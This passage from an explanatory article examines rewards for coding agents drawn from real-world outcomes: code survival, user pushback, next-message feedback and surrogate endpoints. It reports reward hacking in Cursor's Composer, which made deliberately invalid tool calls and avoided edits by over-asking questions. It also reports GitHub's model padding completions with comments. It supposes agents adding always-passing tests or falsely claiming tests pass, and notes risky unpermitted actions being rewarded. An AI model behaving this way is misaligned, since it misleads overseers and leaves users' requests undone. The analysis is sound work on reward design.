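Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested survival more directly in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, using records from the coding agent OpenHands. They trained a critic, a model that reads the log of an agent's work and predicts whether the work will succeed. A critic can pick the best of several attempts or select good examples for training another model.

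The researchers split 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finishes. A segment's survival score is the share of its committed lines that are still in the final merged diff. Only 4% of segments had a score, because the researchers had to be confident which commits came from which segment, and only 6% had a known pull request outcome. To make use of the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 model label segments for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a user's request to undo something, and trained the critic to predict these features too.

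The best critic, trained to count a segment as successful only if every line survived, ranked a successful segment above an unsuccessful one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The equivalent critic trained on whether the pull request was merged scored 58%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better training signal. But the advantage nearly disappeared without the 24 features, when the two scores were 65% and 64%. When training counted a segment as successful if at least half its lines survived, the score fell to 54%. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance on either real-world outcome.

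The researchers also trained a coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in different ways, then gave it 500 benchmark tasks:

| Training segments | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 |
| Chosen at random | 231 |
| Rated highest by the critic | 239 |
| All code survived | 252 |

Selecting by survival gave the best result. Because the benchmark checks solutions with tests, this is some evidence that surviving code tends to be correct. But the random segments came from the full dataset, where most segments have no traceable commit, so some of the gain may come from training on segments that led to any commit. A random sample of segments with commits, including those whose code did not survive, would have been a better comparison. The critic's six extra tasks could easily be due to chance.

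These outcomes also fail to penalise some of the faults among the 24 features. Insufficient testing was associated with a success rate 21 percentage points lower on the SWE-bench benchmark, but in the real sessions the difference was one point and not significant. Success rates were four points higher when the assistant added functionality nobody had requested, and five points higher when it took risky actions without permission. Users who attempt larger projects may see more of both, so the faults themselves may not improve success. But training a model to maximise such outcomes would do little to encourage it to test its work or stay within the request.

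Users' complaints were also only loosely related to these outcomes. The success rate was 13 points lower when users asked for work to be removed or reversed, but did not differ significantly when they made ordinary corrections or expressed frustration. Training a model on pushback would therefore lead to partly different behaviour from training it on persistence.

### Learning from the next message

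A count of pushback doesn't identify which part of the agent's work was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's words to find out. Their method takes the model's original answer and calculates how probable each token was, first without and then with the user's next message in view. The learning signal for token y<sub>i</sub> is

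A<sub>i</sub> = log [π(y<sub>i</sub> | x, o, y<sub>&lt;i</sub>) / π(y<sub>i</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;i</sub>)],

where π is the model's probability, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the answer up to that token. In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less probable. If the probability of a word falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its signal is log 0.2, or about −1.6, and training makes the word less likely in similar conversations.

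In the researchers' examples, the signal was close to zero when the user's next message was unrelated, such as an arithmetic problem after a request for an email. A developer's request for the next feature would then not count as a complaint, which avoids one of the errors in labelling pushback.

They trained four small models on about 14,000 general chat conversations, selected because many contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark tested, and its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B got much better at general chat, but its score on the hard questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its score on those questions also fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. The experiments did not include coding agents, whose users may react to a long series of edits with a single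 short message.

The method also cannot use conversations in which the user leaves without replying. The researchers had to drop about 6,000 of the original 20,000 for this reason.

### How models game the reward

Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward, including behaviour the company never wanted. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases from training Composer on real users.

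An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Training only on sessions that end in a commit would create a similar loophole, because abandoned sessions would be left out and the agent would have no reason to avoid driving users away.

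In the other case, Composer increasingly asked for clarification instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell sharply. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a surviving edit earns 1, a deleted edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. For a hard task where an edit has a 40% chance of surviving, the expected reward for editing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is lower than the 0 for asking a question. Cursor noticed the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward, but it doesn't explain how.

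The same zero reward for inaction usefully trains Cursor Tab to hold back some suggestions. A developer who sees no inline suggestion just keeps typing, but an agent that avoids an edit leaves the developer's request undone. A reward for agents therefore needs to count every request and penalize questions that the agent could have answered by reading the code.

An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning for its completion model favoured longer completions, and the model padded them with code comments. GitHub added limits on comments and penalised unnecessary ones. Such padding could also raise the count of retained characters, because developers may not bother to delete harmless comments.

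Rewarding code that survives for months could have worse effects, although neither company reports them. An agent at the online shop could write a new delivery function instead of correcting the old one, since lines in a new file that nobody opens are unlikely to change. It could also add tests that always pass. The agent could reduce pushback just as easily without doing better work. If it wrongly reports that all the tests pass, the developer may have nothing to object to until much later. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that training on follow-up messages can reward evasive or misleading replies.

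Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, and that a reward that captures what users want leads to a better model. Users probably notice an agent that won't edit. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and many faults take longer to appear. To catch those, a company would have to inspect a random sample of highly rewarded work and track measures outside the reward, such as the numbers of unfinished requests and later bug fixes.

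### When an early signal can stand in for a late one

Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. It could release more than 800 versions while waiting six months for data on code survival, so it has to base release decisions on earlier signals.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial would take years to show whether a drug prolongs life. They sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Correlation with that outcome is not enough to make a surrogate reliable. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients whose heartbeats had responded to such drugs to either a drug or a placebo. Among those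 who took encainide or flecainide, 63 of 755 died, compared with 26 of 743 in the matching placebo group, so the death rate more than doubled even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. If S is the surrogate, T the late outcome and Z the treatment, then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once the surrogate is known, also knowing the treatment should not improve predictions of the outcome. For coding assistants, that means code with the same early retention should later need the same number of bug fixes, whichever assistant wrote it. Suppose developers keep 1,000 suggestions from each assistant intact for ten minutes, and over the next year they fix bugs in 30 of A's and 60 of B's. Ten-minute retention would then miss an important difference between the assistants. A similar problem may arise when comparing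 agent and human code. In the projects that Xia and Miller followed, the two lasted about equally long overall, but agents' lines received bug fixes sooner.

Prentice's condition is hard to meet. In 2000, Marc Buyse and colleagues set out a more practical approach, which is to pool many past trials and check whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A company could do this with its old A/B tests. It would record which version of the assistant wrote each line, follow the code for six months after each test, and check whether the versions that raised ten-minute retention also reduced later bug fixes. Neither Cursor nor GitHub reports such a check in its accounts of these tests.

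If the relationship held across, say, twenty tests, early retention would be a reasonable guide to another change of the same kind, such as a better search tool or a faster model. It would be a poorer guide to a switch from inline suggestions to agents, where developers check the code differently. Training on retention could also break the relationship, because it rewards any way of making code stay, including ways that never came up in the earlier tests. A company that trains on an early signal therefore needs to keep measuring the late one. For example, it could leave a small, random group of users on an older version for several months and compare the bug fixes each group's code needs.
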